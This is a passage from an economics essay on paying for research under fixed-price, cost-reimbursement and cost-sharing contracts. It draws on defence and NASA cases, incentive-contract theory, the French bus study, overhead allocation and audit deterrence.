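The rules allow fixed-price level-of-effort contracts only if there is reasonable assurance that less effort would not achieve the intended result. This condition is awkward for research, because researchers might confirm their first hypothesis as early as the third month. *Agency Implementation of Executive Order 14402* (Rhodes, Tenaglia and colleagues, 2026), the official guidance on this year's fixed-price order, also treats level-of-effort contracts like cost-based ones. Large ones now need the agency head's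 approval, although research contracts are exempt. Grouping the two types makes sense because the buyer bears the risk in both that the work will take longer than expected.

### Two military aircraft and a cargo service

The United States has used fixed-price contracts for several large development projects, with very different results. These projects were mostly engineering, but like research they involved problems that nobody had solved when the parties agreed a price.

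In 1988 the US Navy signed a fixed-price contract with McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics to develop the A-12, a carrier-based stealth attack aircraft. The price was capped at about $4.8 billion. A rival team that included Northrop, which was already building a stealth bomber, never submitted a final bid. The A-12 was overweight and late, and the companies asked the government for relief from their losses. The defence secretary, Dick Cheney, cancelled the programme in January 1991, after the Navy had spent more than $2 billion without receiving an aircraft. The two sides fought over the cancellation in court until 2014, when the companies agreed to provide goods and services worth about $400 million.

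Boeing's KC-46, a refuelling tanker based on its 767 airliner, turned out better for the buyer. Under the 2011 development contract, the Air Force shared any overrun up to a ceiling of $4.9 billion, and Boeing paid the rest. Within months of winning, Boeing expected to exceed the ceiling by about $300 million. It has since recorded losses of more than $7 billion on the tanker. Unlike the vaccine laboratory, Boeing could afford to keep going, and it had production orders and its standing with the Air Force to protect. The Air Force got its tankers late and with defects, but Boeing bore most of the extra cost.

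However, the Air Force will need to buy other aircraft. According to Besser, Boeing's chief financial officer said in 2023 that the company did not intend to sign new fixed-price development contracts, and L3Harris, another defence company, said that firms were increasingly unwilling to bid for them. These statements are partly bargaining, but a contractor that has lost billions on one fixed-price contract will want a larger premium before it accepts another. The Air Force may therefore lose some of what it saved on the tanker by paying higher prices for later aircraft.

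NASA did much better with its commercial cargo programme, which began in 2006 and paid companies fixed amounts for completing agreed steps towards delivering supplies to the International Space Station. SpaceX received $396 million and invested a great deal of its own money. In 2011 NASA used its cost model to estimate that developing SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would have cost about $4.0 billion under NASA's traditional approach and $1.7 billion under a more commercial one. SpaceX had spent about $390 million, including the cost of an earlier, smaller rocket.

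That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fixed price. NASA compared the cost of a real project with a model's estimate for a hypothetical one, and SpaceX also differed from older contractors in how it designed rockets and how many of the parts it made itself. Still, the gap is so large that the saving would be substantial even if the model were badly wrong.

NASA could test the result of the cargo programme by checking whether a capsule reached the station with its cargo intact. SpaceX could also sell launches to satellite operators, so it did not have to recover its whole investment from NASA, while the A-12 had no likely buyer outside the US armed forces. NASA told the companies what it needed carried and left much of the design to them, whereas the military aircraft had to meet long lists of requirements. NASA could also tolerate a failure. When Rocketplane Kistler failed to raise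 enough private money, NASA ended the company's agreement after paying about $32 million.

The KC-46 tanker shows that a testable result is not enough to prevent large losses. The Air Force could check whether the tanker refuelled other aircraft safely, and Boeing has sold some to Japan and Israel, but Boeing lost billions because it had agreed to meet demanding requirements at too low a price. NASA's later programme to carry astronauts allows a cleaner comparison because NASA gave two companies fixed-price contracts for the same service in 2014. SpaceX, whose contract was worth $2.6 billion, has flown crews since 2020. Boeing, whose contract was worth $4.2 billion, has lost about $2 billion, and its capsule came back from its first crewed flight without the astronauts. Because the result could be tested, NASA was protected from paying in full for a service it had not received, but it still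 could not know in advance which company would succeed.

### The current American push

American governments preferred fixed prices long before the current rules. National Law Review's *Is This the End of Cost-Type Contracting?* (2026) traces the recent push to a 2009 memorandum from President Obama, issued after annual spending on cost-reimbursement contracts had risen from $71 billion to $135 billion in eight years. The Department of Defense then moved towards fixed-price incentive contracts like Boeing's, in which the parties share overruns up to a ceiling. These contracts accounted for 17 per cent of spending on major weapons programmes in fiscal year 2010 and 49 per cent in 2019. The article, citing a 2021 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, adds that the department never formally assessed whether the change had improved costs or schedules.

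The April 2026 order that made fixed prices the default also directed each agency to try to renegotiate its ten largest contracts of other kinds within 90 days, though it exempted research and the development of major systems before production. Rhodes and colleagues apply the new approval requirement even to existing contracts, if they are large enough and had at least eighteen months left to run in July 2026. Research is exempt from this too. The rules still expect officers to explain in writing why they chose a firm fixed price for research, which they don't have to do for most other purchases. The FAR Council has given no date for replacing the interim rules with permanent ones, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026).

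Besser's thesis, finished four months before the order, criticises the same preference. He argues that contractors either add a large risk premium or refuse to bid when early development has a fixed price. He adds that the government can't rely on competition to lower the premium because so few companies can build major weapons. He would keep cost-based contracts for early development, add incentives for accurate cost estimates, and move to fixed prices as costs become predictable.

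Besser's argument fits the illustrative project, where the fixed price was the more expensive choice at high uncertainty. The evidence for it is more limited, because he does not measure any risk premiums and lists doing so as a subject for further research. His most striking cases, Boeing's tanker and billion-dollar losses at Northrop Grumman, show companies charging too little for risk. Those losses may have taught them to charge more or avoid fixed-price contracts, but nobody has yet shown how much more they charge. The evidence in favour of fixed prices is also limited, since the GAO found no formal assessment of the last large shift towards them.

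The two sides mostly agree about research itself. Umberger accepts cost-based contracts for research and early technology development, and the order exempts both. The disagreement matters more for work near the edge of research. Holland & Knight expects the order to affect complex services and "development-adjacent work". An agency that hires a firm to clean the data from a vaccine trial might classify the job as research or as an ordinary service, and that choice could now determine how the agency pays the firm.

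Rhodes and colleagues also advise officers to consider using a fixed price for part of a contract if it would not suit the whole. In the vaccine study, the foundation could buy the new blood test at a fixed price, because it can try the test on samples whose status it already knows, and other laboratories might also want to buy the test. It has no similar way to check an explanation of why the vaccine fails, so it would do better to pay for that part on a cost basis.

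## Incentive contracts that share the cost

Under a cost-sharing contract, which falls between full reimbursement and a fixed price, the buyer and the contractor each pay part of every extra pound. If the vaccine laboratory's share, s, is 0.3, the £60,000 it could save by using stored samples adds £18,000 to its profit. The lead researcher may not think that worth a tedious month of negotiation. But the laboratory also bears only 30 per cent of any overrun, so an overrun is less likely to ruin it than under a fixed price.

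### Targets, shares and ceilings

The main American versions are the fixed-price-incentive contract and the cost-plus-incentive-fee contract. Both set a target cost, which is what the parties expect the work to cost, and a target fee, which is the contractor's profit if the actual cost equals the target. A share ratio divides any difference between the two costs. Under a 70/30 ratio, the buyer takes 70 per cent of the difference and the contractor 30 per cent, so s is 0.3. A fixed-price-incentive contract also has a ceiling price, the most the buyer will pay.

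Suppose a buyer and a laboratory sign a fixed-price-incentive contract with a target cost of £1.0m, a target fee of £80,000, a 70/30 ratio and a ceiling price of £1.22m. If the work costs £900,000, the laboratory keeps 30 per cent of the £100,000 underrun, so its profit rises to £110,000 and the buyer pays £1.01m. If the work costs £1.1m, the laboratory's profit falls to £50,000 and the buyer pays £1.15m.

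At a cost of £1.2m, the buyer's payment reaches the ceiling, and the laboratory bears every further pound. Procurement officers call this the point of total assumption:

target cost + (ceiling price − target price) ÷ buyer's share = 1.0 + (1.22 − 1.08) ÷ 0.7 = £1.2m

(The target price is the target cost plus the target fee.) The laboratory still makes a profit of £20,000 at that point and starts to lose money only when the cost passes £1.22m. If the cost reaches £1.3m, it loses £80,000. Without the ceiling, the share ratio would have limited its loss to £10,000.

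This contract therefore shares costs up to £1.2m and works like a fixed price after that. Boeing's tanker contract was of this type.

A cost-plus-incentive-fee contract can have the same target and ratio, but it limits the fee instead of the price, for example to between £20,000 and £140,000.

| Final cost | Fixed-price-incentive: buyer pays | Contractor's profit | Cost-plus-incentive-fee: buyer pays | Contractor's profit |
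|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0.7m | £0.87m | £170,000 | £0.84m | £140,000 |
| £0.9m | £1.01m | £110,000 | £1.01m | £110,000 |
| £1.1m | £1.15m | £50,000 | £1.15m | £50,000 |
| £1.3m | £1.22m | −£80,000 | £1.32m | £20,000 |

The contracts are identical for costs between £800,000 and £1.2m. Above £1.2m, s jumps to one under the fixed-price-incentive contract and drops to zero under the cost-plus-incentive-fee contract. A laboratory that expects to spend £1.25m has a full financial incentive to economise under the ceiling, but none under the minimum fee. But the ceiling exposes the laboratory to unlimited losses, and a small one might run out of money before it finished. When a study could easily double in cost, a laboratory would accept a contract with a minimum fee much more readily, though it would have no financial incentive to economise when the overrun is worst.

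The parties can also agree on different ratios for savings and overruns. Suppose the contractor keeps 40 per cent of savings but bears 20 per cent of overruns, and the cost is equally likely to be £100,000 above or below the target. The contractor gains £40,000 or loses £20,000, so it makes £10,000 on average just because the cost is uncertain. It also has less reason to economise once an overrun looks likely.

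Many buyers want a ceiling on what they pay for reasons that have little to do with incentives. *Incentive contracts for development projects* (2012), a paper for managers of astronomy projects, notes that funders often forbid cost-plus contracts and that boards dislike open-ended commitments. It recommends fixed-price-incentive contracts because they let the buyer see how the project is going and give both sides a reason to save money.

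### The best share

The illustrative project shows how large the contractor's share should be. Suppose lowering the expected cost by x takes effort worth x²/(2k), where k measures how strongly costs respond to effort. In this project the effort is x²/0.4, so k is 0.2.

The contractor keeps s pounds of each pound it saves. Once it has saved x pounds, saving another takes x/k pounds of effort, so it stops when x = ks. With a share of one half, it saves £100,000, half of what it would save under a fixed price.

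The buyer has to make the contract just worth accepting, so in one way or another it pays for the work, the effort and the risk. Its expected outlay is

1.0 − ks + ks²/2 + rs²σ²/2

where r is again the contractor's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the cost. A slightly higher s lowers the cost of the work at a rate of k, but it also adds ks of effort and rsσ² of risk premium. The outlay is lowest where these balance, at k = ks + rsσ², which gives

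s* = k/(k + rσ²)

With r = 5 and a variance of 0.09, s* is 0.2/0.65, or about 0.31. The contractor saves about £62,000, and the buyer pays £969,000 on average. The buyer could write this contract with a target cost of £938,000 and a target fee of £31,000. A target cost of £1.0m and a target fee of £12,000 would give the same payments, so the fee alone is a poor guide to how generous a contract is.

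The best share rises quickly as the cost becomes more predictable.

| Standard deviation of cost | Best share | Expected cost after savings | Buyer's outlay at the best share | Outlay under reimbursement | Outlay under a fixed price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100,000 | 0.80 | £840,000 | £920,000 | £1,000,000 | £925,000 |
| £200,000 | 0.50 | £900,000 | £950,000 | £1,000,000 | £1,000,000 |
| £300,000 | 0.31 | £938,000 | £969,000 | £1,000,000 | £1,125,000 |

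Sharing helps most in the middle row, where reimbursement and a fixed price cost the same and sharing saves £50,000 compared with either. In the top row it saves only £5,000 compared with a fixed price, and checking the contractor's accounts, which a fixed price makes unnecessary, could easily cost more than that. Sharing also makes information less valuable. The pilot study is worth £75,000 to a buyer choosing only between reimbursement and a fixed price, but £49,000 to one who can also share the cost.

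A buyer doesn't need to know k and r precisely to choose a good share. In the bottom row, any share between 0.2 and 0.4 brings the outlay within about £4,000 of the minimum. Even a share of 0.1 saves the buyer about £17,000, more than half of what the best share saves, because small shares carry very little risk. A small laboratory that would never accept a fixed price might accept a share of 0.1.

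The formula treats the risk premium as proportional to the variance, which is only an approximation, and it ignores ceilings, minimum fees and bankruptcy. It also implies that the best share falls as the contractor becomes more averse to risk, which isn't true in every model. *Employing Simple Cost-Sharing Policies to Motivate the Efficient Implementation of Distributed Energy* (Brown and Sappington, 2018) studies electricity companies and finds that the best share can rise with risk aversion.

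The most important assumptions for research are that an auditor can verify the cost and that saving money does not reduce quality. If the auditor cannot verify the cost, a contractor whose share is 0.31 gains 69p for every pound of another project's costs that it charges to this one. If every pound saved destroys 50p worth of research, the buyer gains only half as much from savings, and the best share halves to 0.15. If it destroys a pound's worth, the best share is zero and the buyer should reimburse the full cost.

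### Bidding for a shared contract

Cost sharing also changes competition between contractors. Suppose, leaving aside effort and risk, that one laboratory would spend £0.8m on a study and another £1.0m. The laboratories bid for the fixed payment, A, and the lowest bidder wins and is paid the amount of the second-lowest bid.

Suppose the research would cost one laboratory £800,000 and its rival £1.0m. At a fixed price, the cheaper laboratory wins and receives £1.0m, a profit of £200,000. If the winner instead bears a share s of its actual cost and s is 0.5, the cheaper laboratory needs a fixed payment of £400,000 and its rival needs £500,000. The cheaper one wins, receives £500,000 plus half its actual cost, and makes £100,000. If s is 0.1, its profit is only £20,000. Sharing the cost narrows the gap between the lowest fixed payments the two can accept, so the winner can't ask for much more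 than it needs.

If s is zero, however, the gap disappears. Both laboratories are willing to bid nothing, so the buyer can't tell which is cheaper. If it picks at random, it pays £900,000 on average. Even a small share makes the bids informative, and at a share of 0.1 the buyer would have paid £820,000.

McAfee and McMillan take effort and risk into account as well, and conclude that the best linear contract is usually an incentive contract, though it may be a fixed-price one, and is never cost-plus. Their conclusion depends on competition between bidders, so it's less useful to a foundation that can find only one laboratory able to do the study.

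### Inflated targets

Without competition, the buyer has to negotiate the target cost with a contractor that probably knows more about the likely cost. Suppose a laboratory expects to spend £1.0m but persuades the buyer to accept a target of £1.1m. Without saving anything, it makes an extra £30,000 if its share is 0.3 and £80,000 if its share is 0.8. Raising the share to encourage thrift therefore also gives the contractor more reason to argue for a generous target.

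This makes it hard to judge whether incentive contracts work. If a laboratory finishes £60,000 under target, the accounts look the same whether the lead researcher spent a month negotiating for stored samples or overstated the estimate. F. M. Scherer raised the problem in *The Theory of Contractual Incentives for Cost Reduction* (1964), an analysis of American defence contracting. Contractors bargain over the target as well as the share, so an underrun isn't evidence of efficiency.

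To find out whether incentives lower costs, a researcher needs a separate estimate of what the work should have cost. This could come from the cost of similar work under a different contract. It could also come from an official estimate made before the negotiations, but only if the officials knew enough to make it accurate.

The buyer can also make inflated targets less profitable by offering a lower fee and a smaller share of any savings to a contractor that asks for a higher target. The contractor may then do better by telling the truth.

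### Letting the contractor choose

In *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, Laffont and Tirole (1986) worked out the best menu of contracts when the contractor knows its own cost and the buyer can't see its effort.

This example uses the effort costs of the illustrative project, but here neither side minds risk. Before any effort to economise, the study would cost between £0.8m and £1.2m, with every amount in that range equally likely. The laboratory knows this cost before it signs. The buyer sees only the final cost, so it can't tell a laboratory that saved a lot from one that was cheap to begin with. Pure reimbursement would cost the buyer £1.0m on average.

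The full menu has a contract for every possible cost. The table shows three of them.

| Cost before savings | Target cost | Target fee | Contractor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| £800,000 | £600,000 | £200,000 | 1 |
| £900,000 | £800,000 | £50,000 | 0.5 |
| £1,000,000 or more | Actual cost | None | 0 |

The laboratory with a cost of £800,000 chooses what amounts to a fixed price of £800,000. It lowers its cost to £600,000 with effort worth £100,000, so it is £100,000 better off. Under the half-share contract, it would lower its cost by only £100,000 and be £75,000 better off after accounting for its effort. Under reimbursement, it would gain nothing.

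The laboratory with a cost of £900,000 would gain nothing from the fixed price. It could cut its cost to £700,000, but the effort required would cancel out the £100,000 profit. It does better with the half share, which leaves it with £25,000. A laboratory with a cost of £1.0m would lose under either contract, so it asks for reimbursement.

The £100,000 that the cheapest laboratory keeps is information rent. Suppose two laboratories' costs differ by £10,000. The cheaper one can take the contract meant for the other, put in the same effort, spend £10,000 less and keep s × £10,000 of the saving. The buyer must leave it at least that much more rent than the other, or it will pretend to be the more expensive laboratory. As costs fall from £1.0m to £0.8m, the share s rises steadily from zero to one. It averages one half, so the rent over the £200,000 range adds up to £100,000.

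This also explains why expensive laboratories get weak incentives. If the buyer raised the £900,000 laboratory's share from 0.5 to 0.6, that laboratory would save more. But every cheaper laboratory would then gain more by pretending to have a cost of £900,000, so the buyer would have to pay all of them more. No laboratory is cheaper than the £800,000 one, so the buyer can give it the full incentive without raising any other laboratory's rent. So many laboratories are cheaper than the most expensive one that the buyer gives it no incentive to save.

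The full menu lowers the buyer's average payment from £1.0m to about £983,000. The saving is modest partly because half the laboratories still choose reimbursement.

Laffont and Tirole (1988) point out that their original analysis covers a single period. In repeated dealings, a laboratory that chooses the fixed price reveals that its costs are low, and the buyer may offer it worse terms next time. A low-cost laboratory may therefore choose reimbursement to protect its future profits, even though it could have saved money.

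### Menus with only two contracts

Few buyers would want to offer a different contract for every possible cost. Rogerson (2003), in *Simple Menus of Contracts in Cost-Based Procurement and Regulation*, showed that letting the supplier choose between just two contracts, a fixed price and cost reimbursement, can achieve at least three-quarters of the gain from the full menu. The gain is the reduction in the buyer's expected payment compared with offering only cost reimbursement.

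The result holds when the contractor knows its cost before signing, every cost in the range is equally likely, and the cost of effort rises with the square of the saving. In the example above, the buyer would offer a choice between a fixed price of £800,000 and reimbursement, and laboratories with costs up to £900,000 would take the fixed price. The buyer would save £12,500 on average, three-quarters of the £16,700 that the full menu saves. The simple menu achieves a larger share of the full menu's saving when the range of possible costs is narrower.

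Chu and Sappington (2007), in *Simple Cost-Sharing Contracts*, tested the result with other cost distributions. The two-contract menu does even better when low costs are more likely than high ones, but it can do very badly in the opposite case, achieving less than 20 per cent of the possible gain in one example. Scaled to the illustrative project, that example has possible costs spread over £1.0m, with only one laboratory in sixteen in the cheaper half of the range. A fixed price high enough to attract the expensive laboratories would overpay the cheap ones by far too much, and a lower price would attract hardly any laboratories.

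Chu and Sappington propose replacing the fixed price with a sharing contract and keeping reimbursement as the alternative. In the case just described, that raises the buyer's gain to about 80 per cent of the maximum. They prove that this pair of options achieves more than 73 per cent for every distribution in the family they study. When all costs in the range are equally likely, it achieves 89 per cent, even if the range is wide. A buyer who thinks that most laboratories would be expensive, with an occasional cheap one, should therefore offer a sharing contract instead of a fixed price.

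But to choose the share, the buyer needs to know how hard it is for the contractor to save money. Garrett (2014), in *Robustness of simple menus of contracts in cost-based procurement*, studies a buyer who doesn't know this and can't assign probabilities to the possibilities. Letting the contractor choose between a fixed price and reimbursement of its costs then minimises the buyer's worst-case expected payment. Buyers of research are often in a similar position, so this simpler menu may suit them, even though a better-informed buyer could improve on it.

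Brown and Sappington question whether menus are worth offering, finding that letting electricity companies choose among sharing policies typically gains very little over a single policy. In the example above, though, a single sharing contract that every laboratory would accept costs more than reimbursement, because its terms have to satisfy a laboratory with a cost of £1.2m. The choice between a menu and a single contract matters much more when the contractor has important private knowledge than when both sides are guessing.

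Offering a menu of contracts can even leave the buyer worse off. *Simple contracts* (2022) analyses a contractor whose ability and effort are both hidden and whose results depend partly on chance. In some such cases the buyer does best by offering a single contract, because a contractor that doesn't mind risk would use any choice to get a larger payment. Research results depend heavily on chance, so the neat sorting in the table above may not happen in practice.

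### French buses

The best-known attempts to measure the effect of these contracts come from routine services. Gagnepain and Ivaldi (2002), in *Incentive regulatory policies*, used 531 yearly observations of 59 urban transport networks in France from 1985 to 1993. The networks were in cities with more than 100,000 people, excluding Paris, Lyon and Marseille. In each city a single operator ran the network under either a fixed-price or a cost-plus contract with the local authority.

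After estimating how costs depend on output, wages and other inputs, Gagnepain and Ivaldi found that average costs were about 4 per cent lower under fixed-price contracts. A simple comparison would have been misleading, because unadjusted average costs were 30 per cent higher under these contracts owing to the scale of the networks.

That figure could still be wrong if efficient operators had chosen fixed prices and inefficient ones had chosen cost-plus contracts, as they would from a well-designed menu. This seems unlikely, because authorities renewed contracts automatically before 1993 and only 1.1 per cent of the arrangements changed type during the period. Gagnepain and Ivaldi also found no significant difference in underlying inefficiency between operators on the two types of contract.

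Gagnepain and Ivaldi then compared the existing contracts with the best menus of contracts an authority could offer, and published results for fourteen cities. In all seven cities with cost-plus contracts, even an authority that knew only the highest and lowest possible levels of inefficiency could have done better with a menu. Bordeaux would have gained about 25 million francs. The seven fixed-price contracts did better than a menu designed with so little information would have, and Lille's was within 2,000 francs of the best possible result. They suspect that authorities need good information to set a fixed price well. For cities with cost-plus contracts, they recommend a menu of two contracts, one fixed-price and one cost-plus.

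The estimate of the cost difference is more convincing than the welfare figures. Gagnepain and Ivaldi didn't observe managers at work, but their model implies that managers make no effort to cut costs under a cost-plus contract, and part of the loss they attribute to such contracts follows from that assumption. They also assume that an operator's underlying inefficiency never changes, which rules out operators learning to run buses better.

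### From buses to research

None of the French contracts in the study shared costs, so they provide evidence only for s = 0 and s = 1, and any conclusion about a share of 0.3 has to come from theory. The American defence department's large shift to fixed-price-incentive contracts might have provided evidence about shares in between, but the department never assessed the results.

Even for the extremes, a research project differs from a bus network in two ways that affect the answer. Gagnepain and Ivaldi could estimate what a network ought to cost because they had nine years of data on 59 similar networks. A foundation commissioning one vaccine study has nothing similar to compare it with, so it will have more trouble detecting an inflated target. The quality of a bus service is also easier to judge than the quality of research.

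The French effect was also small. In the illustrative project, effort can cut costs by up to £200,000, or 20 per cent, before it stops being worthwhile. If researchers could cut costs by only 4 per cent, as the French operators did, k would be 0.04. With a standard deviation of £300,000, the best share would then be 0.08, and sharing would save the buyer less than £2,000, which would hardly justify a more complicated contract. Researchers may well have more room to save than bus companies, because they choose their own methods, while a bus company has to run the routes the city specifies. But the French study can't show how much more they could save.

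Research plans also change more than bus routes do. Suppose the vaccine laboratory discovers halfway through that it needs a new blood test for £150,000. If the parties treat this as a change to the work, they raise the target and the laboratory loses nothing. If they treat it as an overrun, a laboratory with a share of 0.3 loses £45,000. Under reimbursement, it would lose nothing either way.

*Incentive versus Transaction Costs* presents a model, inspired by private construction, in which such disputes are central. The buyer can pay for a more complete design at the start or for renegotiation later. In the model, cost-plus contracts are better than fixed prices for complex projects, where a complete design is expensive. Under some conditions, one of these two simple contracts is also better than a sharing contract. Exploratory research has the least complete designs, so this argument counts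 against sharing costs early in a project, when nobody knows what the experiments will show.

The French evidence therefore applies best to the routine parts of research, such as sequencing ten thousand samples or running a standard clinical trial. As with bus services, many organisations do this work and a buyer can compare their costs. The 4 per cent figure doesn't carry over, but the general finding that contractors spend less when they keep what they save probably does.

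### Shares that rise as a project matures

If uncertainty falls as a project goes on, the best share should rise. In the illustrative project, it would go from 0.31 to 0.5 to 0.8 as the standard deviation fell from £300,000 to £100,000. In their Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *An Economic Analysis on Risk Sharing, Incentivization, and Defense Procurement Contract Design*, Miller and Clift (2025) propose a similar shift for major weapons programmes, from cost-plus-incentive-fee contracts during early development to firm fixed prices as production approaches.

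Their proposal is also meant to stop contractors from inflating the target. The contractor names its target cost, and a higher target brings a lower target fee and a smaller share, s. The fee falls by s pounds for each extra pound on the target. The method comes from earlier work by Chong Wang and Joseph San Miguel, and the menu for the vaccine study in the table above follows the same rule. A laboratory that expects to spend £800,000 under the half-share contract could name a target of £1.0m instead, but it would lose its whole £50,000 fee and gain nothing from finishing under target.

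Miller and Clift also consider a simpler method, in which the buyer deducts a penalty from the fee based on the square of the gap between the estimated and actual cost. This encourages honest estimates, but it penalises a contractor as much for finishing below its estimate as for finishing above it. They prefer the other method because this one discourages saving.

Their most specific advice on timing is to set this penalty by multiplying the squared gap by 0.1 to 0.3 in the earliest phases, 0.3 to 0.6 in full development and 0.7 to 1.0 near production. These weights are meaningless without a unit of money. If the parties count in millions of pounds, a weight of 0.3 turns a £100,000 error into a penalty of £3,000. If they count in thousands, the penalty is £3m. A buyer could adopt the idea of increasing the penalty over time, but not the weights.

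The thesis relies on theory and simulated figures. Miller and Clift list two tasks for later research, a trial in real programmes and a check on whether contractors respond to the menu as the theory predicts.

A trial would also have to deal with contractors who anticipate the higher share. Suppose the laboratory bears 20 per cent of its costs in the first phase and 80 per cent in the second, when it will need a £50,000 machine. If it buys the machine early, it pays £10,000 instead of £40,000. It might also avoid looking too efficient in the first phase, since the buyer will use that phase's costs to set the next target. The buyer could reduce both problems by fixing the later shares and the method for setting later targets before work starts, but it would then have to commit before learning how uncertain the rest of the project is.

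## Checking what research really cost

Cost reimbursement and cost sharing both base the payment on what the contractor says it spent. In the illustrative project, an auditor can verify that figure. A real auditor can usually confirm that a laboratory paid an invoice or a salary, but confirming that the money was spent on the buyer's project, or that the project needed it, is much harder.

### How reported costs go wrong

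The simplest problem is padding, in which the contractor charges for things the research didn't need or never received. Suppose the vaccine laboratory orders £12,000 of chemicals, uses £7,000 worth on the study and gives the rest to a team working on something else. The supplier's invoice is genuine, and by the time an auditor arrives, both teams have used up the chemicals.

Staff time is harder to check, because often the only evidence is the researcher's own timesheet. If she costs £100,000 a year and records 45 per cent of her time against the study instead of the true 30 per cent, the foundation pays an extra £15,000. An auditor can check that she wasn't on holiday and that her percentages don't add up to more than 100. Even an honest record is partly guesswork, since an afternoon's reading may help two projects. If one of them has run out of money, she will be tempted to charge the time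 to the other.

Shared equipment has no single correct price. Suppose a machine costs £100,000 a year and is available for 2,000 hours, of which the vaccine study uses 1,000 and a commercial job uses 500. If the laboratory divides the cost by the hours used, it charges the study about £67,000. If it divides by the hours available, it charges the study £50,000 and has to cover £25,000 of idle time from its own funds. Both methods are defensible, so the laboratory can choose the one that lets it charge more to a client who reimburses costs. Shared computers raise the same problem, including at AI laboratories.

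A contractor can also relabel existing work as part of the commissioned project. Suppose another grant was already paying for £100,000 of blood tests. The laboratory lists them under the vaccine study and spends the freed money on something else. The tests took place and concern vaccine failure, but the foundation has paid £100,000 for results that would have existed anyway. To challenge the charge, an auditor would have to show what the laboratory would have done without the contract.

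### One overhead pool, two projects

Overhead can distort a laboratory's choices even when its accounts contain no false entries. Rogerson (1992), in *Overhead Allocation and Incentives for Cost Minimization in Defense Procurement*, showed how this happens in American defence firms. These firms charged only a fairly small part of their costs directly to particular products and spread the rest over all their products, usually in proportion to the labour each one used.

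Suppose the vaccine laboratory spends £200,000 on salaries for the study, whose costs the foundation repays, and £200,000 on salaries for a sequencing job it does for a company at a fixed price. It also has £300,000 of shared overhead. It divides the overhead in proportion to salaries, so it charges £150,000 to each project, and the foundation pays £350,000.

Suppose the laboratory now spends £100,000 on technicians for the study who contribute nothing. The study then accounts for 60 per cent of salaries and therefore £180,000 of overhead, so the foundation pays £480,000. That is £130,000 more than before, and the company still pays its fixed price, so the laboratory keeps £30,000 after paying the technicians.

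Rogerson's formula gives the effect of one more pound of useless salary on profit:

R × (φ − m) − (1 − φ)

R is the overhead per pound of salary, φ is the fraction of an extra pound of cost that the project's buyer repays, and m is the salary-weighted average of φ across all the contractor's projects. The first term is the gain from moving overhead to a buyer who repays more of it. The second is the part of the wasted pound that nobody repays. In the example, R is 0.75, φ is 1 and m is 0.5, so the laboratory gains 37.5p from the first wasted pound. The gain shrinks as the study takes up more of the payroll.

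Rogerson used cost data from four aerospace contractors to estimate that an extra dollar of direct labour on a well-funded contract without competition brought in between $1.20 and $1.44. This measures the strength of the incentive and doesn't show that the firms acted on it.

A laboratory can shift overhead onto a study whose costs are reimbursed without hiring idle staff, by doing work in-house that an outside firm would do for less. An outside firm might analyse the vaccine samples for £100,000, while the laboratory's own staff would cost £110,000. Using staff also moves another £32,000 of overhead to the study, so the foundation pays £42,000 more and the laboratory is £32,000 better off. On its fixed-price job, the laboratory has the opposite incentive, to buy machines and outside services even where staff would be cheaper. Rogerson predicted that defence firms would automate and outsource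 too little on products whose prices followed their costs, and too much on the others.

Auditors can't easily stop this, because the laboratory really did spend the money. Rogerson notes that they are fairly good at finding out whether a firm spent what it said it would, but fairly poor at judging if the spending was necessary.

A contractor may shift overhead onto a cost-based contract or away from it. Rogerson points out that defence firms often accepted cost-based contracts with ceilings below what they expected to spend. Once a project reaches a firm ceiling, charging another pound to it brings in nothing, so the contractor would rather charge its overhead elsewhere.

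The remedies Rogerson discusses include charging as many costs as possible directly to the project that caused them and paying for joint costs separately. If the foundation had agreed at the start to pay £150,000 towards the laboratory's joint costs, the laboratory would have received no extra overhead for the useless technicians. The two sides would still have had to agree on the £150,000, and joint costs, as Rogerson defines them, don't belong to any one project even in principle.

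### How often to audit

Audits cost money, so a buyer wants to do only as many as it needs to keep contractors honest. Robert Townsend analysed this problem in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979). In his model, only a borrower sees how well its business has done, and the lender must pay to find out. If the lender has to decide in advance exactly which reports it will check, the best contract resembles ordinary debt. The borrower owes a fixed sum, and the lender investigates only when the borrower says it can't pay.

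A foundation could similarly pay £400,000 for the vaccine study without looking at the accounts, and audit only if the laboratory asked for more. A laboratory that spent £350,000 would keep the remaining £50,000 and have no reason to lie about its costs. The foundation would spend less on audits but give up its claim to any unspent money.

David Baron and David Besanko's *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing* (1984) analyses a regulated firm that knows its costs better than the regulator does. The regulator concentrates its audits on firms that report high costs, because a firm would want to overstate its costs, and penalises a firm whose costs turn out to be lower than it claimed.

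Checking some claims at random can be cheaper still, as Townsend recognised. Suppose a false claim gains the contractor G. If an audit exposes it, the contractor repays G and also pays a penalty, F. With an audit probability of p, lying doesn't pay if

(1 − p) × G − p × F ≤ 0, or p ≥ G/(G + F)

If audits catch only a fraction d of false claims, the buyer has to divide this rate by d. The table shows the rate needed to deter a false claim of £40,000.

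| Penalty on top of repayment | Audit rate if every audit succeeds | Audit rate if half succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | Deterrence impossible |
| £40,000 | 50% | 100% |
| £60,000 | 40% | 80% |
| £160,000 | 20% | 40% |

Asking for the money back is therefore a weak deterrent. The American False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each claim. Even without that penalty, triple recovery means that auditing one claim in three is enough to deter overcharging, provided audits always detect it. Audits of staff time will succeed much less often, so more of those claims would need to be audited.

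Whether auditing is worthwhile also depends on the size of the claims. Suppose an audit costs £5,000 and always detects a false claim, and the penalty is £60,000. Auditing 40 per cent of projects costs an average of £2,000 per project. If one laboratory in ten would otherwise make a false claim of £40,000, deterring it saves £4,000 per project. If the false claim were only £4,000 and the penalty £6,000, the audit rate needed to deter it would still be 40 per cent, but the saving would be only £400 per project. A buyer with many small projects might do better to accept some padding or pay fixed prices.

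A buyer also has to carry out the audits it has announced, but if the threat works, every laboratory submits honest accounts and the buyer would rather save the £5,000 an audit costs. Laboratories that foresee this will start to cheat. A buyer that isn't bound to its plan audits only if it expects to recover at least the cost of the audit. In the £40,000 example, it collects £100,000 from each cheat, so it audits only if at least one laboratory in twenty is cheating. A buyer can avoid this problem by giving the audits to a separate body with its own budget and a fixed number to do.

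### Small reserves and friendly auditors

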